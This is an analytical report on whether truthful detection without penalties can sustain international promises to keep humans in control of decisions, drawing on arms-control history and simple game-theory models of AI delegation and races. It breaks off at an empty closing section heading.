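# Verification without enforcement in agreements to limit delegation to AI

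## What a restraint agreement promises, and what verification leaves undone

In a restraint agreement on artificial intelligence, rival states or firms promise to keep specified decisions under human control or to limit how far they delegate those decisions to AI. Delegation means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, decisions that people used to make. A general who lets software pick and strike targets has delegated, and so has one who signs every order but approves whatever the software recommends, because the signature no longer affects the decision.

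The few agreements of this kind are recent and short, so most of the evidence on how such promises fare comes from arms control, environmental treaties, and proposals to pause or limit the development of AI. Unlike a missile or a refrigerant, an AI system that makes a decision could also report having made it. If such reports were truthful, no party could break its promise in secret. It is much less clear that the threat of exposure would be enough to make a party keep its promise.

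### Why rivals delegate decisions they would rather keep

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition pushes people out of decisions even when nobody sets out to remove them. Economies and states serve human interests tolerably well, they argue, because both have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. That need weakens as AI systems become better substitutes. A firm whose managers review every investment loses ground to one whose AI system decides faster and, eventually, better. A state that relies on people for defence or regulation risks falling behind one that does not. On this account, firms and states that yield to the pressure eventually displace those that resist it.

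Suppose two states face each other across a narrow sea, each with an air-defence network. An officer needs about ninety seconds to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and an AI system needs two seconds. Both governments would rather leave the judgment to officers, because a mistaken shot could start a war that neither wants. But if only one side hands the decision to AI, it gains almost a minute and a half in any clash, and the other side may lose its aircraft while its officers are still deciding. Each government therefore has a reason to switch first, and a further reason if it suspects that the other already has. Both can easily end up with automated networks, which they like less than leaving the judgment to officers.

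Kulveit and colleagues describe other causes of delegation besides rivalry. Governments may also want AI administrators because they work around the clock, apply rules consistently and form no power base of their own. An agreement between rivals doesn't remove these motives, and a government that delegates for its own convenience has no reason to join one. The case for restraint agreements therefore covers only decisions that both sides would leave to humans if each trusted the other to do the same. The number of such decisions is an open question, since the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* rests on incentives rather than measured losses.

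Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues consider rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they are not very hopeful about such rules. The more value a party gives up by following a rule, the stronger its incentive to evade it. In the air-defence case, the ninety seconds that make the promise worth having also make it tempting to break. If only some countries adopt a rule, those that decline may also end up with the most powerful economies. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and to depend on international coordination even for that.

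### What governments have promised so far

The best-known commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". The readout covers the commitment in one sentence and does not mention penalties or how either side would check the other. Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told journalists that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

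In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan also explains that the agreement did not arise from a worry that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. The agreement therefore had little depth, meaning that it hardly changed what the parties would have done anyway. If both governments keep the promise, that will not show that promises hold without penalties, because neither had much wish to break this one.

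It is also unclear what would count as breaking the agreement. An AI system that filters the warning data, ranks the options and leaves a president four minutes to choose among them might determine the decision even though a human formally makes it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls for more clarity on how human oversight would work across the various functions that feed into nuclear decisions. A year and a half after Lima, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still urging the two governments to let experts work out what implementation would involve in practice.

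In November 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump went further, at least by the US account. After they met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The air-defence networks above would need an officer for every shot under the broader wording, but the narrower wording might not cover them at all. The report mentions other safeguards without describing them, and it mentions no penalty. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

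Britain's proposal is more elaborate. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
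- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reports and independent checks are real ways to find out who breaks the rules, which the two US-China commitments lack. But the announcement attaches no consequences to what they reveal. The fines it mentions belong to a separate British bill on cyber security. A dedicated British AI law will not fill this gap soon, because the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Negotiations may well weaken the Compact. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations and a timetable so tight that consensus will be hard to reach.

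### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms control distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is gathering facts that bear on whether a party keeps its promise. Verification is judging from those facts whether the party complies. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Ifft stresses that governments make this judgment at the political level, and that everyday usage calls both activities verification. Inspectors may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because a verdict may need information from other sources and partly because withholding a verdict keeps their visits less confrontational. Enforcement, which need not be a formal sanction, is whatever leaves a violator worse off than if it had complied.

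In the air-defence case, monitoring means keeping a log that shows an officer approved each interception and how long the officer took. Verification means deciding whether an approval given in two seconds still counts as human control. The other state's response to that finding is enforcement if it is severe enough.

Truthful detection is the assumption that reports of violations are accurate, for instance because honest AI systems state who made each decision. From here on, this report assumes it in full. The assumption removes many old verification problems. Ifft describes Cold War accusers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions. He also explains that inspectors who find nothing should still hesitate to certify compliance, because they may have visited the wrong site, or the right one on the wrong day. With truthful detection, false alarms cannot occur, and in the strongest version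 of the assumption, the absence of a report proves compliance. The parties still have to agree on what "human control" means, because an accurate record of a two-second approval does not settle whether two seconds are enough.

The assumption is generous, because most verification methods are not ready to use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed these methods and judged that the vast majority need years of research first. The methods include inspectors who count chips in data centres, chips that attest to their location, and limits on the data links between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join in a large training run. Two other methods come close to truthful AI witnesses: a single AI system that both sides trust to examine the other's models, and AI systems built to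 refuse to violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart thought the second approach probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years and substantial effort, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Their survey concerns the development of AI. Delegation would be harder to monitor because it happens wherever a finished model runs, and they describe monitoring every running copy of a model as difficult.

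The survey runs to more than 140 pages but excludes enforcement from its scope, along with matters such as benefit sharing and scientific collaboration. That is a sensible boundary for a technical study. But Scher and Thiergart argue for verification because some governments may see a strategic benefit in violating an agreement, and the others should not have to rely on goodwill. Detecting a violation does not remove that benefit. If a state gains ninety seconds by cheating, it keeps that advantage even after the other parties see the violation in the log.

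### What cheating is worth

A simple game between two states makes the gap precise. Its numbers come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, not from data, and applying them to delegation is a further extrapolation, but their order is right for the air-defence case. Each state either keeps the promise or breaks it, and the table shows what one state gets, depending on what its rival does.

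| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the promise | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| State breaks it | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without detection, each state does better by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival keeps the promise, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival breaks it. So both states break the promise and get 1.0 each, although they would have gotten 2.5 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

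Now add detection. Let p be the probability that the rival discovers the violation in time, and suppose that on discovering it the rival stops keeping its own side of the agreement. The cheat then falls back to open competition and gets 1.0. A cheat who escapes discovery keeps the 3.2. On average, cheating is worth

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 3.2 − 2.2p.

Keeping the promise is worth 2.5. Cheating has no advantage once 3.2 − 2.2p is no more than 2.5, so the probability of detection, p, must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is a low threshold, which a monitoring system that missed two violations in three would just meet. If the value of undetected cheating rose from 3.2 to 5.0 with the other values unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 63%, still well short of certainty.

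All of this depends on the rival's response. If the rival carries on as before after discovering a violation, cheating is worth 3.2 whatever the probability of detection, p. If the rival responds to a discovered violation with probability r, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2pr, and deterrence requires pr ≥ 0.32. Even when detection is certain (p = 1), r must be at least 32%. If the rival responds to only one violation in four, a state that is certain to be caught expects 2.65 from cheating and 2.5 from honesty.

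The injured state does have a motive to respond to a violation, because open competition gives it a payoff of 1.0 and continued restraint only 0.6. But it must act within the response window, which is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which responding no longer helps. A truthful report that arrives after the window has closed adds no more to deterrence than no report. Gan measures the window in months for a pause in AI development. It could be far shorter for delegation, if a state only needs to switch on a system it has already built and tested.

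The response to cheating need not be a return to open competition. When detection is certain and a consequence always follows, cheating brings no net gain if the violator loses at least 0.7, the difference between 3.2 and 2.5. The loss could come from a rival cheating in return, a fine, a closed market, or perhaps just public disgrace.

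## The view that truthful exposure deters cheating

Disgrace is the easiest of these losses to impose, because other governments only have to believe the report. People who rely on exposure argue that determined cheats are rare, that many rivals would keep a promise if they could see the other side keeping it, and that a proven cheat loses more in later dealings than a one-round game shows. If so, an accurate record of who made each decision would prevent most cheating, and penalties would matter only in a few bad cases. People who hold this view rarely argue that shame alone stops a determined cheat.

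### Breaches that nobody planned

The best-known version of this view is in *On Compliance*, by the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993). Political scientists call their approach the managerial school because it treats most broken promises as problems to manage rather than offences to punish.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally try to keep the treaties they sign. They say openly that this is an assumption. No statistic could test it, they argue, and they ask how anyone would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they give reasons to find it plausible. Governments have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they follow the rule by default. Inside a ministry that is used to obeying rules, an official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to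 do. Governments also helped to write the rule, and would hardly have signed it if it ignored their interests. (That last reason cuts both ways, since a rule that suits everyone who signed it may have little depth.)

On this view, most lapses have more ordinary causes than greed. One is vague wording. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars on the periphery of their territory. Some Soviet radars stood as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the periphery. Another cause is limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could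 not produce the figures without technical help. Large economic changes also take time, so an honest government can appear to be cheating if it is assessed too early.

Punishment fixes none of this, so Chayes and Chayes recommend better ways to settle disputes about what an agreement means, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Their most striking example is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge with its ballast water. They kept tightening the limits, but the results were modest because it was hard to check what captains released at sea. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100%. Easy checking wasn't the only reason the requirement worked, though, since separate tanks also physically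 stop the oil from mixing with the water.

Delegation has no comparable record, but the argument still applies fairly well. A defence ministry may not know in which of its units human approval has become a formality. If the AI system in an air-defence network truthfully reported that officers now approve interceptions in two seconds instead of ninety, the ministry would learn this along with its rival. The two governments could then discuss staffing, training or a minimum time for approval. Much of the drift towards delegation would probably happen because officers got used to the software being right, without anyone deciding to break the promise.

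Chayes and Chayes rely on what they call jawboning to deal with the rare deliberate breach. The suspected state has to explain itself, the others rebut its excuses, and it eventually faces a "stark choice" between obeying the rule and openly flouting it. The Soviet Union went through this after it built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. For years Soviet officials insisted that the radar tracked objects in space. They eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it, although the United States had never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Exposure worked, but slowly, and Washington had also tied the matter to progress on future arms control. Truthful detection would eliminate most of the years of denial, though there might still be too little time to respond.

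### When reassurance is enough

Antonia Chayes (2006), writing alone in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, later said that verification is meant both to deter would-be violators and to reassure the parties that comply. In some rivalries, an agreement needs only the reassurance, and a small change to the air-defence game shows which ones.

In the original game, a state facing an honest rival got a payoff of 3.2 from cheating and 2.5 from keeping the promise. Suppose these payoffs do not include the risk of accidental war. Suppose also that a single automated network creates this risk, that the risk lowers each state's payoff by 1.2 on average, and that a second automated network does not increase it. Each state's payoff then falls by 1.2 in every outcome except the one in which both keep the promise.

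| | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps the promise | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| State breaks it | 2.0 | −0.2 |

Neither side now wants to automate first, because cheating on an honest rival pays only 2.0. But if the rival has already automated, a state still does better by following, since the danger exists anyway and slow officers only add to its losses. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. What each state does depends on what it expects of the other. If it thinks that its rival will keep the promise with probability q, keeping the promise is the better choice when

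2.5q − 0.6(1 − q) ≥ 2.0q − 0.2(1 − q),

that is, when q is at least 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. A government that puts the chance at 40% will automate, although it would rather not, and although its rival may feel exactly the same. A truthful report that officers still make every decision pushes q towards certainty and removes the reason to automate. Nobody has to threaten anything. In the original game the same report would not have helped. It might even have hurt, because cheating gained 0.7 against a rival that kept its promise and only 0.4 against one that did not.

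Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is an assurance game. In their illustration, restraint is worth 10 to each state if both show it, and racing is worth 1 to each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two figures, but their argument only works with the figures as given here.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to show restraint.

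Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can push a state to take a risk it would rather avoid. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds. Evidence that lowered its estimate for China below 10% would reverse the decision, at least if the government had no other reason to build.

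*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses ground whatever its rival does. The formula has no term for the harm that a state's own system might cause, because the model treats strategic defeat as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a later one. The two camps mostly agree on the game theory but disagree about how much governments fear their own AI systems.

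The fear of catastrophe may not have to be large to deter cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could keep both sides in an agreement if they value winning the race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and if defecting first gives at most a 75% chance of winning. A rough version of the calculation values the balance of power at 1 and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, and a chance of catastrophe of about 11% reduces this to 1, the same as the existing balance. The required chance rises sharply with the value of winning, reaching about 56% if winning is worth three times as much as the balance of power.

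*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the games that can arise between two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. Which game arises depends mainly on how much harm losing control would do, compared with the advantage of winning. If the harm is very high, both states pause without needing reassurance, and if it is low, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will exploit it, in which case truthful reports could reassure them. It is also possible that the leader pauses while the state behind races to catch up, and exposure gives the state behind no reason to stop.

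Roussel and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. An AI witness should therefore report who makes the decisions and reveal as little as possible about how capable the systems are.

Nobody has measured such payoffs for delegation, so judging which game a decision resembles involves guesswork. A decision fits the altered air-defence game if delegating first creates a danger to the state that outweighs its gain, and delegating still helps a state whose rival has already done so. Nuclear launch probably fits best. A government gains little from launch software while its rival's president still deliberates, and an error could destroy both countries. But it might feel forced to automate retaliation if it believed the other side had automated its attack. Air defence could fit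 either the altered game or the original dilemma, depending on how likely a mistaken shot is to start a war. Most commercial delegation looks more like the original dilemma, since the first firm to delegate gains an advantage and faces no comparable catastrophe.

Reassurance is also a large part of the case for verifying agreements on AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China seem to have backed away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. With effective verification, they argue, countries could be more confident that corner-cutting rivals would not exploit their caution. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance alone:

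- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The last three, which rely on people, could offer some assurance with little preparation. All six address the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas software that decides when to fire may need far fewer chips. Like Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues do not cover enforcement.

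### What a proven cheat loses later

Where the game really is a dilemma, reassurance fails and the case for exposure rests on reputation. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, assumes that states care only about their own interests, and explains why they might still keep a burdensome promise. A state with a good reputation can make credible promises, so it gets larger concessions in later negotiations. Other states expect it to comply even when compliance is fairly burdensome, while they expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only when compliance is easy. They revise these expectations when a state's behavior surprises them, so Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a state in the middle of a civil war loses none by neglecting an environmental treaty that everyone knew it could not carry out.

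In the original game, a cheat whose rival does nothing gains 0.7, so the loss of reputation would have to outweigh that to deter cheating. If exposure made each later agreement worth 0.2 less to the cheat, the losses over four agreements would exceed the gain. If the prize for cheating rose from 3.2 to 5.0, it would take thirteen agreements. A government that expects to negotiate about AI for decades might foresee that many, but one that expects AI to settle the rivalry within a few years would not.

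Guzman accepts that a party can want the prize more than its good name. He writes that reputation "acts at the margin", and that stronger motives outweigh it more often in national security than in trade. His model also implies that reputation deters cheating least when the temptation is greatest, because if the prize is so large that everyone expects a party to cheat, cheating does not harm its reputation.

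There are two partial answers. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that the usual account counts only a violator's exclusion from future treaties. Violations can also serve as focal points for identifying a security threat, which would harm the violator in the area where Guzman's mechanism is weak. Negotiators can also try to limit what a violator gains before others start to distrust it. If truthful systems reveal the first unit that stops asking its officers, that gain is very small. This works only if delegation spreads gradually, not if a government can switch over a whole network at once.

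Reputation at home may matter as well. Chayes and Chayes describe how non-governmental organisations press governments to comply, especially on the environment and human rights, both inside treaty bodies and in national politics. Such groups need evidence, which a public record of who makes each decision would provide. They also need members or voters who care about the promise. That seems plausible for courts or welfare offices, whose decisions affect people directly, but much less so for air defence, where the records would probably be secret and many voters might welcome a faster system.

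In historical cases, the effect of reputation is rarely easy to separate from that of other pressures. In 1989 Japan gave up its right to opt out of a ban on ivory trade, and the head of its Environment Agency supported the move "to avoid isolation in the international community". But the United States had hinted at trade sanctions, and other members of the treaty had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto.

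### What detection contributed in North Korea

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, defend exposure on different grounds. They argue that the role of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty, is to find violations and report them credibly, and that neither has the power to enforce anything. They conclude that both fulfilled this role in North Korea, whose nuclear weapons critics often cite as proof that the treaty failed.

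North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but accepted full inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples and waste from its facilities and concluded that it had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. Agency officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms. North Korea then refused inspectors access to two waste sites. In April 1993 the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council, which based Resolution 825 on that finding rather than on any government's intelligence. Talks with the United States led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production. The arrangement lasted until 2002, when a secret uranium programme came to light, and North Korea left the treaty the next year.

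Peh and Park argue from this that, in general, credible findings make enforcement easier because they identify the violator and justify a response. Such findings also discourage cheating by making exposure more likely, and they show honest states that others are complying. An AI log that both sides trusted could offer similar advantages over a spy agency's accusation.

North Korea's case supports the first of these claims better than the second. The prospect of inspection did not stop its government from submitting a false declaration, and exposure did not shame it into opening the waste sites. It agreed to the freeze in return for energy aid, relief from economic sanctions and a security guarantee, after the United States proposed United Nations sanctions and considered air strikes. Antonia Chayes similarly judges that during the Cold War the weapons themselves deterred both sides far more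 than verification did.

Peh and Park acknowledge that detection cannot guarantee enforcement or compliance. They expect their argument to apply best where an impartial inspectorate has a formal link to a body that can coerce, as the agency has to the Security Council. The US-China understandings on human control have neither an inspectorate nor such a link. Even if the two governments created an inspectorate and linked it to the Council, each could veto any action against itself.

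## The view that only a credible penalty deters

Peh and Park think inspectors have done their job once they find a violation and report it credibly. A second group of writers thinks the harder task is responding to the violation. They argue that a government that expects to be caught will still cheat if it also expects to gain overall, so detection deters only when a serious penalty is likely to follow.

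### What a violator asks

The argument goes back to Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) reasoned that the risk of detection deters nobody unless the likely consequences outweigh the gains from a violation. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", when the arms control debate was largely about how to catch violators. Roberts (2001) sets out the steps of the argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

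A government that is thinking of cheating considers whether, after being discovered, it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the other side's reaction. In the air-defence case, a state that has automated its network might discourage a response by hinting that trade talks would suffer. It might circumvent one by keeping an officer at the console to press a button. Or it might absorb a year of sanctions because it thinks the ninety seconds are worth it.

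Iklé then considered the possible reactions, starting with world opinion. He doubted that it could quickly produce political or military changes that hurt the violator, partly because "memory is so short". He also wanted evidence the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. Truthful AI witnesses could supply such evidence, but they can't make public anger last longer.

Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Sanctions are also hard to keep up, because the injured country usually has other business with the violator and may not want to risk it over a violation that has already happened. International organisations could help to sustain the will to punish, though a violator could exploit their weaknesses. He concluded that economic and political sanctions would probably fail without military measures behind them.

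Leaders who have sold an agreement to their voters may also choose not to act because they don't want to admit that it has failed. The Wall Street Journal's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, a commentary by a former Reagan administration official who opposed easing sanctions on Iran, describes how such leaders first prefer not to notice a violation. If they can't ignore it, they call the evidence inconclusive, and if the evidence is conclusive, they belittle the offence. Truthful detection would make the first two responses much harder to use. It would do little about the third, since a government that wants to avoid a dispute could still say that a two-second approval counts as an approval.

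### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheat

Iklé divided military responses to violations into two kinds. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the agreement. For example, if one state automates its air defences, the other does too. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if there had been no agreement, for instance because its rival starts a build-up it would not otherwise have paid for.

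He thought that restorative responses deter weakly because they offer the cheat a bet it cannot lose: "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the injured side responds, the cheat is back where it would have been anyway. The cheat comes out ahead if the violation goes unnoticed or if the injured side proves unable to respond, and truthful detection rules out only the first of these.

The bet is only free, however, for a government that places little value on the agreement. In the original game from the first section, mutual restraint was worth 2.5 to each state and open competition 1.0, so a cheat that provoked a return to competition lost 1.5. Now suppose that a government signed mainly to slow its rival down and values mutual restraint at only 1.2. If detection is certain and the rival gives a restorative response with probability r, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2r, as before. If a punitive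 response pushes the cheat's payoff down to 0 instead, cheating is worth 3.2 − 3.2r. The table shows how likely a response must be before cheating stops paying. (The values of 1.2 and 0 are invented for illustration.)

| Value of mutual restraint to the violator | Restorative response | Punitive response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 91% | 63% |

A government that strongly wants the agreement will keep it even if its rival is rather unreliable about responding to violations. Iklé worried about the half-hearted signatory, which a restorative response restrains only if that response is almost certain. Harsher penalties help restrain both kinds of signatory, but they also have a drawback.

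Punishment also harms the punisher. Iklé wrote that countries that want to deter violations must show that they are ready for a "double sacrifice", by paying more for defence and by risking fiercer military competition. Suppose the injured state gets a payoff of 0.6 from doing nothing, 0.7 from punishing the violator, and 1.0 from returning to open competition. After a violation, a government that looks only at its own payoffs will choose the milder response of returning to open competition, and the violator can work this out in advance.

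The usual remedy is to decide how to respond before a violation occurs. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, advise the United States to identify the most likely violations before signing an agreement and to decide, as far as possible, how it would respond to each. They admit that governments may not like to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. They also warn against drawing red lines that a government will not defend, since each one it abandons makes its next threat less credible.

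Forty years after Iklé's pessimistic assessment, Roberts judged that the problem itself had hardly changed, although much around it had. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle complaints, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. But agreements with many members had brought a new difficulty, because a violation that threatens one member may hardly matter to another. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. A broad compact on human control of AI would probably face the same indifference, since an automated air-defence network mostly endangers neighbouring countries.

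### Why a good record can mislead

The managerial school can answer Iklé that most states keep most of their treaties, and that hardly anyone punishes them when they don't. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that record but dispute what it shows.

They ask the reader to imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by playing easier music, so she can't judge the value of rehearsals from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

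Governments choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating a rule that they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance might therefore mean either that states would keep any promise without enforcement or that they only sign promises that need little enforcement.

To tell these apart, Downs and colleagues need a measure of difficulty, which they call depth. In principle, an agreement is deep if it captures much of what the parties could gain from perfect cooperation. Nobody can observe those potential gains, so they measure depth by how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

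They use tariffs to show why depth matters. In the model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Both gain from cutting tariffs together, but each would gain more by raising its own again while the other keeps its word. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. If each country answers a violation by going back to high tariffs for a while, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting only two periods. Even a permanent return to high tariffs supports a cut of no more than about 37%. In Iklé's terms, returning to high tariffs is a restorative response, so on these numbers the countries would need some further penalty to sustain a deeper cut.

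The same reasoning applies to delegation. Suppose a state has delegated the number of decisions that suits it best. It loses almost nothing by handing the first few back to people, because the software was barely better at them, but it loses more with each further decision. As a rough model, let a state that hands back a share d of its decisions lose d², and let it gain d when its rival does the same. Each side then gains d − d² from the agreement. A state that returns those decisions to the software while its rival keeps the agreement gains a further d².

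When the depth of the promise, d, is 0.1, the agreement is worth 0.09 to each side and cheating adds 0.01. When d is 0.4, the agreement is worth 0.24 and cheating adds 0.16. Making the promise four times as deep therefore multiplies the gain from cheating by sixteen, but the value of the agreement by less than three.

### Evidence from environmental agreements

If Downs and colleagues are right, deep agreements should have stronger enforcement than shallow ones. Downs (1998) reports in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that depth and enforcement have a correlation of 0.74 in a set of multilateral environmental agreements, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. He also finds that organisations such as the European Union and the World Trade Organization tightened enforcement as their members' cooperation deepened, which managerial theory does little to explain.

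The figure is striking for this kind of research, but it supports only a tentative conclusion. Downs presents his data as a first step, and he and his colleagues had already conceded that their estimates of depth are crude. A correlation also doesn't show that the enforcement provisions caused anyone to comply. Negotiators may have added them because they believed that deep promises need them or, as Downs himself mentions, because firms at home demanded proof that foreign competitors would face the same rules. A better test would compare deep agreements with and without penalties to see which held, but if Downs is right, there should be few without penalties. The agreements in his data also all concern the environment, where a violation rarely threatens anyone's survival.

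Chayes and Chayes, of the managerial school, argue that a high chance of discovery deters a deliberate cheat whether or not sanctions follow, because it lowers the cheat's expected gain. That works when the gain depends on secrecy, but the gain from automating air defence mostly does not. A rival could reduce that gain by changing its tactics, but Downs would count this as enforcement, which he defines to include anything a state expects to offset its gain from cheating. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, as Downs acknowledges.

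Their other replies concern the drawbacks of punishment. Ronald Mitchell, another member of the school, points out that a single violation often isn't worth retaliating against, and that retaliating by breaking the same rule also hurts the members who complied. Chayes and Chayes add that retaliation can start a long exchange of reprisals, and that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, which makes such sanctions look illegitimate. These are good reasons to expect little punishment, but they don't show that deep agreements can work without it, and if both sides are right, deep agreements will be rare.

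### How deep is a promise about delegation?

Like the Lima commitment, a promise never to automate nuclear launch is currently very shallow. Almost any penalty would be enough to deter violations, and perhaps none is needed.

But the promise may not stay shallow. An agreement's depth depends on what a state would do without it, and that changes as weapons get faster and AI systems get better. If a government came to believe that its president would have two minutes to respond to an attack, and that software could use those minutes far better, keeping the promise made in Lima would require it to give up a great deal. The agreement would then need a penalty that it does not have, even though its terms had not changed.

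It isn't clear what that penalty could be. Roberts notes that the United States would not respond to a Russian violation of the biological weapons ban by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969, because it sees little value in having one. A government that regards launch software as dangerous to itself would be similarly reluctant to install it in retaliation. It might do so out of fear, as the second section described, but the penalty would then endanger both countries.

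A promise to keep humans in most commercial decisions would be deep from the first day. A bank that pays people two dollars each to review ten million decisions a year would save $20 million by quietly letting software decide. Even if accurate monitoring exposed every such bank, a regulator that penalised only one in four would need a penalty of more than $80 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, and the saving grows as the software improves. Firms could hardly punish one another by delegating in return, because that would end the restraint they were trying to protect. Thousands of firms would also have to keep the promise, and Downs observes that the incentive to punish a violator falls as the number of members rises.

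Air defence lies between these two cases. In general, the promises about delegation that rivals could most easily keep without penalties are those that currently make the least difference. They still have some value, because a promise is easier to obtain before anyone has a strong reason to break it.

### Making no agreement

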